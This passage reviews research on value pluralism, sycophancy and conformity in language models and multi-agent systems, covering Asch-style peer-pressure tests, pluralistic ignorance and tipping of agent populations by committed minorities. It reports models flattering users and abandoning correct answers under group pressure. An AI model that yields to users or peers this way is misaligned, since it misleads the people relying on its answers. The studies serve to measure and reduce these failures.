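One objection to pluralism is that developers should exclude some answers on moral grounds, however many people support them. If 10 per cent of a population thinks that employers should be free to reject applicants because of their religion, a model that matches the population will defend that view in one answer out of ten.

The usual reply is that somebody has to set the floor. Ali and colleagues warn that small groups of developers often define the norms, and that fixing principles in advance can enforce a narrow set of values. Halpern and colleagues add that a written list of principles is itself a way of combining people's views, and that someone must still use judgement when the principles conflict. A model can hardly do without a floor, however, since presenting the reasonable views requires deciding which views are reasonable. The dispute is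 therefore mostly about how much the floor should cover. The more contested questions it settles, the closer the model is to having a single set of values again.

Another objection is that plural training makes models less safe. The ratings study gives some support to both sides. Preserving disagreement made the models less toxic, so a wider range of views did not require more harmful answers. But models trained on ratings from liberal and White participants improved on emotional awareness by 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points more than those trained on ratings from conservative and Black participants, respectively. Models trained on women's ratings improved on toxicity by 3.4 points more than those trained on men's. Giving every group its own model could therefore leave some groups with a model that scores worse on such measures. That would not show that their preferences are mistaken, because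 the measures contain value judgements too.

A more general drawback is that distributional models give contradictory answers by design. The side effects Jo found also suggest that changing a model's opinions can disturb unrelated abilities. Steering does better on consistency, because coherent examples made the models in the study by Mahbub and colleagues more logically consistent. Where consistency matters, as in legal or medical advice, a developer could have the model describe the disagreement in every answer instead of sampling one side.

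### How pluralism can collapse within a conversation

A third concern is that a steerable model will flatter its users. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a model can represent many views across its conversations and still not use any of them to challenge the person it is talking to.

Suppose 60 per cent of users support a policy, 40 per cent oppose it, and the model agrees with the view each user states. Across all its conversations, the model supports the policy 60 per cent of the time, which matches the population, but no user hears the opposing view from it.

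The argument rests on earlier evidence that models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users at the expense of truth or balance. Sharma and colleagues found this in assistants from several major developers. Shapira and colleagues showed formally that preference training amplifies the tendency when the preference data favours agreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that raters usually judge one reply at a time. When a user is annoyed, raters may well give a higher rating to a reply in which the model gives in, even if the user has offered no new reason.

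They propose three behaviours to keep disagreement visible. The model should acknowledge that its view is partial, point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only for a reason such as new evidence or a new argument. They call this last behaviour repair, and their Pluralistic Repair Score is meant to distinguish it from giving in to pressure.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100, using questions about contested values. Both models shifted towards the user's view, and the quality of repair was low. The researchers describe the test as a small illustration. Scoring also requires judging which reasons count as principled, and they acknowledge that people with different values may judge this differently.

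There is a case for letting users choose the perspective a model takes. If someone asks for advice from a religious or feminist standpoint, a model that keeps objecting would be imposing its developer's values. This does not conflict with the argument about repair if the model can follow a request such as "Argue this from my church's position" without treating the opinion "I think my church is right" as a request to agree. In practice the difference will often be unclear, especially for systems that infer a user's values from past conversations.

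### Five cultures in one system

If one model struggles to represent several sets of values, a group of agents might do better, with each agent representing a different culture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Alignment* with 18 models and the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, politics and trust. They used 223 of the survey's 260 questions about values.

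The main experiment had five agents, from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. A short instruction gave each agent its country and told it to answer according to the typical values of that culture. The distance between two agents is

distance = 100 × √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²

Here xₖ and yₖ are the positions of the two agents' answers to question k on its scale, and Δₖ is the largest possible difference. Value diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents, so it is 0 if they all answer identically. For the human comparison, Xu and colleagues replaced each agent's answers with the most common answers in its country.

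The table shows the scores when all five agents ran on the same model, for a selection of the 18.

| Model | Value diversity |
|---|---|
| Human reference | 44.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.06 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.44 |

No model reached the human figure, and newer models were often less diverse than older ones from the same developer. Because of the square root, the scores understate the gap. If all questions had equally long scales, two agents that took opposite extremes on 13 per cent of them and agreed on the rest would score about 36. To score 44, they would have to take opposite extremes on about 19 per cent.

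Some of the models' diversity also comes from randomness in sampling. When Xu and colleagues made all five agents Chinese, the scores for nine models still ranged from 4.57 to 15.21. These scores can't simply be subtracted from the main results. If the randomness is independent of culture, the squared distances add, so removing noise of 15 would lower a score of 36 to about 33.

The human figure has weaknesses too, because it uses only the most common answer in each country. This discards all disagreement within a country. It can also exaggerate differences between countries. If 52 per cent of people answer yes to a question in one country and 48 per cent do in another, the two countries are counted as disagreeing completely.

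### Diversity and accuracy are separate

The researchers also measured alignment, meaning how close each agent's answers were to the most common answers in its own country. Across the 18 models, the correlation between alignment and diversity was −0.12. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction. Agents running on Grok 3 gave answers close to their countries' but also close to one another's, with a diversity of 25.18. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro differed more from one another but matched their countries less well.

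A diversity score is therefore informative only alongside alignment, since the two together show whether agents differ in the ways that the cultures do. If every question had four options and the agents answered at random, their diversity would be about 53, higher than the human figure.

### Mixed models, other countries and larger groups

Mixing models helped a little. Xu and colleagues scored all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points higher than the best single model, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the human figure. The best-aligned combination gained 1.51 points of alignment. A more balanced one gained 3.18 points of diversity and 1.21 of alignment over a comparable single model. Since alignment rose as well, the extra diversity was not all noise. But these combinations were picked from nearly two million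 using the same answers that determined their scores, so one chosen in advance would probably gain less.

Changing the countries did not close the gap either. For three recent models, the researchers tried all 11,628 groups of five countries from a list of 19. The most diverse group scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the model, and most groups scored between 20 and 30. They also varied the number of agents from 2 to 19 and compared the most diverse group of each size with the most diverse group of countries of that size in the human data. The relative gap was fairly small at first and widened as the groups grew.

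Xu and colleagues also tested decisions by having each agent choose four of 13 public projects to fund, such as green energy or support for immigrants, and repeat the vote 20 times. They compared the five countries with the lowest diversity to the five with the highest, using Claude Opus 4.7 for all the agents. The low-diversity group concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the high-diversity group voted for many more. Two other models showed the same pattern. Because the groups contained different countries, the result does not prove that diversity itself caused the wider spread of votes.

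### When the agents see each other's answers

In all of these tests the agents answered separately. Xu and colleagues then showed each agent the other four agents' answers to a question, labelled by culture, and told it that it could consider them before answering. Social identity theory, from psychology, suggests that contact with other groups can strengthen people's attachment to their own, so seeing the other answers could have made the agents' answers differ more.

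They moved closer together instead. Diversity fell in all six models tested, by 1.27 points on average, while alignment mostly rose, but by much less. If diversity had been equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would have fallen in all six only about 1.6 per cent of the time. Over five rounds, some models, including Claude Opus 4.7, stayed at their level after the first round, many others kept losing diversity, and none returned to its starting level.

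The average loss from one round is about three-quarters of the 1.65 points by which the most diverse mixture of models beat the best single model. This loss fits the definition of conformity, since the questions stayed the same and the agents' answers shifted towards those they saw. But seeing other answers might also have made the agents answer less randomly, which would reduce diversity without erasing any cultural difference and could explain the slight rise in alignment. Repeating the exchange with five agents from the same country would help separate the two effects, because any fall in diversity could then only come from reduced randomness.

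## When an agent gives up its own answer for the group's

The five cultural agents gave more similar answers once they saw each other's, but it was hard to tell whether they had yielded, because questions about values have no correct answer to give up. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch avoided this problem by asking people about something they could see for themselves. Most tests of conformity in language models adapt his design.

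### Asch's experiment and two kinds of influence

Asch's participants judged which of three lines was as long as a standard line, after several other people had answered aloud. The others were working for Asch, and on most trials they all named the same wrong line. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that participants went along with the wrong answer about 32 per cent of the time, but only about 5.5 per cent if one other person gave the right answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that conformity reached full strength with a majority of only three.

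In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people follow a group. Under informational influence, people treat the others' answers as evidence about what is right. Under normative influence, they go along to be accepted or to avoid conflict. When applied to a model, these terms can describe only which prompt changes alter its answers, and do not imply that it wants to belong.

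### Adapting the experiment to models

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question alone.
2. If the question has a correct answer, the researchers usually keep it only if the model got it right.
3. They ask the question again, this time with the answers of other "participants", who all choose the same wrong option. These answers are normally scripted.
4. They count how often the model switches to the group's answer.

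*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this method on four families of small models. Adding more participants had little effect on accuracy when they gave randomly chosen wrong answers instead of the same wrong answer, so the agreement mattered rather than the length of the prompt. Llama 3 8B conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects). Models also conformed more on questions where they had given their own answer a lower probability.

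Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, also tested the effect of a shared history with peers. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 questions, mostly on reasoning. When six peers gave a wrong answer, the largest models from five series got wrong an average of 23.5 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly alone. This rose to 31.3 per cent when the same peers had answered earlier questions correctly.

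A single answer to a question does not show how close a model was to answering differently. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore asked six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill the gap in each of ten sentences 100 times. They then gave each model a choice of words that included the one it had used most often and an alternative. Each model chose first alone, and then after up to ten participants had all chosen whichever of the two words the model chose less often. The table shows how much more often the models chose the group's word when there were ten participants.

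| Alternative to the favourite word | Increase, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A word the model often gave by itself | 49 |
| A new word with nearly the same meaning | 30 |
| A new word with some of the same meaning | 24 |
| A new word with a different meaning | 0 |

Current models still conform, but hardly at all towards answers far from their own. For words they already used, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Conformity increased with group size up to five participants and changed little between five and ten. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they didn't test this. Several words can fit a gap equally well, so switching between them isn't a mistake.

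### Conformity on questions a model can solve

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, from a text version of Asch's lines to science questions and logic puzzles. Seven peers gave the same wrong answer. They counted a response as conformity only if the model had solved the question alone and then chose the group's wrong option. The conformity rate averaged 13.3 per cent. Among the six models that solved at least 70 per cent of the questions alone, it was 10.4 per cent, about a third of Asch's figure.

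Each model tended to conform more on tasks that the other models found hard, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Lucky guesses could explain some of this. A model that knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest will guess about 15 correctly, so it will appear to have solved 55. If it follows the group on those 15 and keeps the 40 answers it knew, its conformity rate is 15 in 55, or 27 per cent. The same behaviour gives a rate below 3 per cent for a model that knows 90 of the answers.

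A single peer who gave the right answer reduced conformity among Asch's participants but not, on average, among models. Average conformity was 14.1 per cent with this ally and 13.3 per cent without, a difference that was not significant. With the ally, the four largest models conformed slightly less, while five of the smaller ones conformed more. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that one dissenter reduced conformity even when the dissenter was also wrong.

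### What the model is told about its peers

In a further test, Soffer and colleagues told each model which family it belonged to and labelled every peer as a member of that family or as a GPT model. They repeated the test with the labels "AI" and "human", and with two arbitrary groups, Blue and Green. The labels did not change the peers' wrong answers. Without labels, conformity was 13.3 per cent.

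| Type of label | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Models followed peers from their own family more than twice as often as peers labelled GPT. Most of that difference came from models discounting the GPT peers, since the increase for same-family peers was not statistically significant. The labels Blue and Green had at least as large an effect, although they carry no information about reliability. But models followed human majorities about as often as unlabelled ones.

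Agents that follow other models less will keep more of their disagreements, which could favour mixed-model groups. But every majority in the experiment was wrong, so the results don't show whether agents would discount correct majorities too. They may well do so, because when a correct peer from the other group contradicted a wrong majority from the model's own group, average conformity to the majority rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent.

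### Going along in public

Normative influence is easier to test when there is no right answer. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked models to vote in a meeting on whether to display apples or bananas in a room. The prompt gave the model one preference and its peers the other. With four peers, four of the six models conformed more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 showed this difference only when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations or that the members would keep working together. In a separate test of informational influence, five models conformed more when their peers had already seen the room.

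A named ballot provides no evidence about fruit, so its effect fits normative influence. The model may also have taken the mention of names as a hint about what the researchers expected.

Normative influence can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each believes the others support it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested eight models in 100 scenarios, such as a neighbourhood's plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. Each group had 20 agents, all running on the same model. The prompts gave 16 agents a private objection to the policy and the other four a private reason to support it. The prompts also told the 16 objectors that others seemed supportive, and that their goal was to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

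The objectors' public statements were neutral or supportive in 64 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the model. YS then removed the goal of fitting in, the statement about the others' support, or both. The table shows the conformity rate for five of the eight models and the average for all eight.

| Model | Full prompt | Without the goal | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
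| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 91.6% |
| Average of all eight | 84.9% | 73.1% | 71.9% |

The goal explains much of Llama's conformity but almost none of Kimi's. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction and not from the instructions, but the ablation does not establish this because it removes only two parts of the prompt. The objection is still labelled "private", and the prompt apparently still describes who has endorsed the policy. YS also does not report how objectors speak in public before anyone else has spoken, so it is unclear how much they were responding to the others and how much to the setting.

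To see whether one dissenter could get others to speak up, YS inserted a message that voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone shared them. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48 per cent of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in at most 26 per cent for seven other models. When the dissenter claimed that several others had privately agreed, the figure rose to 64 per cent for GPT-4o and from 9 to 47 per cent for Llama. Citing an anonymous poll in which 80 per cent were opposed was less effective than this claim, at 25 per cent for GPT-4o and 36 per cent for Llama. Kimi never changed in response to any of these messages.

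### Why the two sets of figures are compatible

The two studies measured different behaviour, so their rates of 10 per cent and 94 per cent do not contradict each other. Soffer and colleagues asked factual questions that the model had already answered correctly. YS assigned agents an opinion and asked them to discuss it in a group, with instructions that favoured harmony. An agent that kept its private view but spoke diplomatically would count as conforming in YS's study.

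The measured conformity rate also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that of 100 objectors, 40 speak against the policy, 35 stay neutral and 25 support it. YS's rule counts both neutrality and support as conformity, so the rate is 60 per cent. Under a rule like that of Soffer and colleagues, which counts only those who adopt the group's position, it is 25 per cent. YS classified statements by keywords, which may have understated conformity. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, human raters found 70 per cent conformity where the keywords gave 58 per cent.

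Even on factual questions, a single model's conformity rate varies widely between experimental set-ups. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed models six peers' answers and asked them to reconsider. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B lost 80 per cent of its correct answers. In BenchForm it lost 35 per cent, and in the study by Soffer and colleagues it switched to the group's answer at most 17 per cent of the time.

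An agent can also change its answer because it is asked again. When all six peers said they were unsure, the four models in the study by Qu and colleagues changed 25 per cent of their answers on average.

### When resisting the group is the error

Weng and colleagues and Qu and colleagues also measured the harm of resisting the group when it is right. They tested models that had first answered wrongly and then saw every peer give the correct answer.

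| Model and study | Lost a correct answer when peers were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, Weng | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Weng | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qu | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Qu | 18.4% | 5.0% |

The Qwen models followed almost any unanimous group. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B were hard to mislead but also hard to correct. In the study by Qu and colleagues, models on average gave up 15.6 per cent of their correct answers when their peers disagreed with each other, and 62.9 per cent when the peers were unanimously wrong. Unanimous correct peers raised the rate of correction only from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent. The increase may have been smaller partly because the questions a model first got wrong were harder, and because the peers gave no reasons.

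Homogenisation weakens the case for following a group because it makes the members' answers less independent. Suppose an agent and six peers are each right 60 per cent of the time on questions with two options, and all six peers disagree with the agent. If everyone's errors are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that the peers are right, and the agent should switch. If the peers are copies of one model that always give the same answer, they count as a single opinion, and the chance is only 50 per cent.

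BenchForm contains a clear case of mistaken resistance. In one protocol, the peers answered the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. The models got wrong 47.2 per cent of the final questions that they had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but these models moved away from the group's answer. An agent may have good reason to doubt peers with a poor record, but it has no reason to abandon its own answer just because they agree with it.

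### Committing to a private answer first

Soffer and colleagues recommend, but did not test, having each agent commit to an answer before it sees any others and combining these answers before discussion begins. The experiment by Qu and colleagues suggests that a prior answer gives an agent little protection. Each model's first answer remained in the conversation, but models still gave up most of their correct answers when their peers were unanimously wrong. No study here compared agents that had committed to an answer with agents that had not, so the commitment may still have had some effect.

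The more reliable benefit comes from having software store and count the first answers, because later conformity cannot alter that count. In YS's scenarios, a private tally would have shown that 80 per cent of the agents were opposed. But counting only first answers discards any corrections made in discussion, and agents that share a model may all start with the same mistake.

### Asking for reasons or a second look

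Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it answers seems to help if the group is always wrong. In the tests by Soffer and colleagues, this cut conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the effect of the labels. Qu and colleagues found a similar reduction, from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, when the peers were unanimously wrong. But the models also became less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right. The reasoning behind the first answer stayed in the conversation, which may have made the model more likely to repeat that answer.

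Asking the model to reconsider after it had seen the group's answer had the same drawback. This lowered the loss of correct answers from 63.9 to 41.2 per cent, but it also lowered the correction of wrong answers from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent. The overall effect depends on how often the group is right:

accuracy after seeing the group = a + q(1 − a)b − (1 − q)ah

Here *a* is the agent's accuracy when it answers alone, *q* is the probability that the unanimous group is right, *b* is the rate at which the agent corrects wrong answers, and *h* is the rate at which it loses correct ones. The formula assumes that an agent never abandons a correct answer that the group shares, and that the group's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the agent is right. For an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time when it answers alone, the average rates give these results.

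| How often the group is right | Accuracy without reconsidering | Accuracy after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 54% |
| 80% | 69% | 66% |

Reconsidering helps the agent with the unreliable group but hurts it with the reliable one. Whether or not it reconsiders, the agent gains from seeing the group's answer only if the group is right more than about 65 per cent of the time. Reconsidering therefore makes the agent less responsive to the group, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

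The effect also varies by model. When Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check after seeing a wrong answer from peers with a good record, the loss of correct answers fell from 44.4 to 22.8 per cent in Llama 3 70B but rose from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent in Qwen2 72B. Prompts that described the model as an independent thinker reduced losses in both but also made both less likely to accept correct answers from the group.

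### Hiding who the peers are

Judging by the averages in the study by Soffer and colleagues, removing the labels that show which group peers belong to would reduce conformity to a wrong majority from the agent's own group (from 16.7 to 13.3 per cent) but increase conformity to one from another group (from 7.6 to 13.3 per cent). Anonymity could therefore increase conformity in a mixed-model group. Hiding names also may not conceal a peer's model, because models differ in how they begin and end their answers.

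The case for removing titles is stronger. Qu and colleagues found that when peers were divided, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" made agents give up correct answers more often (20.6 per cent, up from 15.6) and correct wrong ones slightly less often. Soffer and colleagues found that an unverified safety credential raised the rate at which models followed a wrong majority from 13.3 to 19.6 per cent. A system could also hide each agent's vote from the others, since named ballots increased conformity in most of the models that Bito and colleagues tested.

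### Training or steering against sycophancy

Developers can reduce sycophancy towards users through further training or by steering the model's internal activity while it runs. None of the conformity studies discussed here tested whether these methods also reduce conformity to peers. Soffer and colleagues doubt that the two tendencies are the same, because preference training rewards a model for pleasing the user, not a third party such as a peer. A general tendency to agree would also not explain why a model in the Blue group follows Green peers less than unlabelled ones.

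Zhu and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that instruction-tuned models conformed to peers less than their base versions did, although preference training can make models more sycophantic. This is weak evidence because the two versions differ in many other ways. Training against sycophancy might leave conformity to peers unchanged, or it might make agents resist everyone, including peers who are right. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model before and after such training, with both correct and incorrect groups, in conversations long enough to show whether the effect wears off.

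## How a population of agents settles on one opinion

Most conformity tests put one agent in front of scripted peers whose answers never change. In a real group the peers can switch too, and each agent that joins the majority makes it larger for the next agent. A mild tendency to follow others can therefore lead a whole group to one opinion, sometimes one its members would otherwise have avoided. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in nine language models and used a formula from physics to predict where a group ends up.

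### The experiment and the formula

In the main simulations, 50 agents all ran on the same model.

1. Every agent starts with one of two opposed opinions, A or B, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels".
2. Software picks one agent at random and shows it the opinions of the other 49, in random order and under random names.
3. The agent replies with the opinion it wants to support, which may be the one it already held.
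4. The software picks another agent, and so on until the agents have had many turns.

The prompt offers no reward for agreeing. It also leaves out the agent's own previous opinion, so nothing ties the agent to its earlier choice.

The balance of opinion in the group is

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

Here N is the size of the group, of whom N_A hold A and N_B hold B. The balance is 1 if everyone holds A, −1 if everyone holds B and 0 if the group is evenly split. The probability that an agent chooses A is

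P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so P runs from 0 to 1 as support for A grows. The majority pull β sets how steep the curve is. If h is 0 and 60 per cent of the group hold A, an agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 69 per cent of the time when β is 2. Near an even split, a majority therefore stays about the same size at β = 1 and grows at higher values.

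The bias h shifts the point at which an agent is equally likely to choose either opinion. That point comes when 55 per cent of the group hold B for h = 0.1, and 70 per cent for h = 0.4.

De Marzo and colleagues fitted the formula to the nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most political and six trivial, such as pizza against pasta. Nearly all combinations of model and opinion pair followed the same curve once the researchers allowed for their different values of β and h. For a few models and pairs, they also varied the temperature, prompt wording and group size. The shape of the curve did not change, although the wording shifted β and h somewhat.

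### How a group gets stuck

The same formula describes a simple model of a magnet, the Curie-Weiss model, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. Physicists have long known that such a magnet can stay pointed against an outside field. In the same way, a group of agents can stay on the side that its own bias opposes. This requires a β above 1 and a bias weaker than a critical value:

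critical bias = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

| Majority pull β | Critical bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 |

Suppose that β is 2 and the agents are biased towards A, but 95 per cent of them currently hold B, so m is −0.9. If h is 0.1, each agent that answers has a 3.9 per cent chance of choosing A. That is less than the 5 per cent who hold A now, so support for A shrinks. If h is 0.4, the chance is 11.9 per cent, so support for A grows. The table shows the expected balance when all the agents update at once, which leads to the same end points as updating them one by one.

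| Updates | h = 0.1 | h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| 3 | −0.93 | −0.41 |
| 4 | −0.93 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.93 | 0.64 |
| 6 | −0.93 | 0.97 |

The group with the weaker bias stays near −0.93, while the other moves to A. The weaker bias would still bring the group to A from an even split, but once more than about 60 per cent of the agents hold B, the pull of the majority outweighs it.

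A finite group does not stay stuck for ever, because enough agents will eventually choose A by chance at about the same time. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the formula implies an average wait of tens of thousands of rounds in a group of 50, but only several hundred in a group of 20. A round gives each agent one turn on average.

### How often it happens

By this criterion, groups could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs when running on Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent on GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 random pairs for each of the nine models, starting ten groups per pair at a balance of 0.9 against the bias. The critical bias correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed stuck from those where they recovered.

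One such pair for Gemma was "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". Groups that began evenly split always moved towards self-identification. Those that began at −0.4 ended on either side, and nearly all of those that began at −0.8 settled on biological sex. There was no such trap when Gemma groups chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, or when Llama 3.1 8B groups were given the gender pair, and every run in both cases went to the favoured side.

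De Marzo and colleagues describe a stuck group as misaligned, even though its agents are individually aligned. They use "misaligned" to mean only that the group's opinion is opposed to its agents' own bias, so a group stuck on pasta would qualify if its agents leaned towards pizza. The claim that the agents are individually aligned is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers estimated the bias, h, from prompts that always listed other agents' opinions, and a model may lean differently when it answers alone.

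### Tipping by a committed minority

A committed minority can move a group into the trap. Suppose the group with β = 2 and h = 0.1 has instead settled on A, with m at about 0.97, and is then joined by agents that support B whatever the others say. The regular agents respond to all the opinions they see, including the newcomers'. According to the formula, if there are 50 regular agents, 14 newcomers would only weaken the majority for A among them, but with 15 the group can no longer stay on A and drifts to B.

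If the 15 then leave, the regular agents still see one another's new opinions, which are nearly all B, so the group settles near −0.93. Six agents committed to A would be enough to bring the group back, because the bias would help them. With between 0 and 14 agents committed to B, the group can hold either opinion, depending on what happened earlier. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. It doesn't require any agent to have a memory, because the current opinions preserve the effect of the earlier pressure.

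With h = 0.4, it would take about 37 supporters of B to shift the group, which would return to A after they left. De Marzo and colleagues found that, on the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents shifted a group of 50, and the group did not shift back after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

Thirty-five agents are 41 per cent of the combined group, which is not a small minority. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10 per cent can be enough for some pairs. They tested this by raising and lowering the number of stubborn agents in increments, and the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones. However, they gave the group only 50 steps to adjust to each new number. If one step is one agent's turn, as it is elsewhere in the paper, each agent answered only about once before the number changed again, and some of the measured hysteresis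 could be delay.

A minority's influence also depends less on its size than on its share of what the other agents read. A few accounts that post constantly, or that a platform promotes, could have as much influence as a much larger group.

When there are more than two options, the route from one convention to another also affects whether a group switches. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measures how many committed agents it takes to replace each of several conventions with each of the others. The number ranges from none to a majority, depending on the pair. Attackers who cannot move a group directly from one convention to another may therefore succeed by moving it to a third convention first.

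### What changes as the group grows

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested groups from two agents to tens of thousands. They used a naming game, in which software pairs two agents at random and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt describes its last five meetings but not the rest of the group, so any agreement across the group has to arise from agreement between pairs.

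Running a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories. They then drew the agents' choices from these probabilities. In smaller tests, the results closely matched those from running the models directly.

A GPT-4o agent has no clear preference between "White" and "African" before it meets other agents, but the larger a group of these agents was, the more reliably it converged on "African".

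| Agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one these average out and a slight but consistent pull decides it instead. The tanh model behaves similarly. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses A only 60 per cent of the time, but a very large group that starts evenly split will almost certainly settle on A.

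The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (a Qwen model choosing between "Black" and "White"). A test with a few dozen agents may therefore miss a bias that appears in every large deployment.

Interaction between agents could amplify a preference, create one or reverse it. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen because the initial preference affects only an agent's first choice, and later choices depend on what the agent remembers. Suppose that agents start by saying X 60 per cent of the time and Y 40 per cent. After a mismatch, an agent that said X always switches to Y, while an agent that said Y switches to X only half the time. Mismatches then increase the number of agents using Y on average, so Y can become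 the group's choice.

The direction also depended on the model. Given the choice of "her" or "his", groups running on Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her", and those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference, so testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this difference.

The effect of size is less clear in groups where every agent sees all the others. For groups of 20 to 500, De Marzo and colleagues found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to weaken. A higher β and a weaker bias both make getting stuck more likely. But according to *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026), an earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that agents followed majorities less closely in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues' later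 test covered only three models and three opinion pairs, so it does not settle the question.

### Conventions that spread only part of the way

Flint and colleagues adapted their prompt from a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, which showed that agents who only try to match their current partner can arrive at one word for the whole group. It also found that the group could favour a particular word even when individual agents did not. In both studies, any agent could meet any other.

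In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) restricted which agents could meet. They placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in one of eight fixed networks, where each agent had three neighbours. In each round, two neighbours each chose one of ten letters and scored points as in the study by Flint and colleagues. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten meetings.

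The number of letters in use fell quickly. Half the runs were down to three or fewer letters after about 200 rounds, or about 25 meetings per agent. Only a minority of runs had reached a single letter by then.

The outcome depended on both the network and the length of memory. Short paths connect all the agents in the four networks that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call decentralised, while agents in the four centralised networks form tighter clusters with longer paths between them. The table shows how long the number of letters took to reach its final level, and how often partners matched in the last 50 rounds.

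| Network | Meetings remembered | Rounds to settle | Matches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

With longer memory, agents in the decentralised networks settled more slowly, probably because they kept acting on outdated or conflicting experience. Agents in the centralised networks settled faster, because they met the same few neighbours repeatedly and could agree on a letter locally. But the centralised networks also kept more letters in use, so their agents settled quickly into separate groups.

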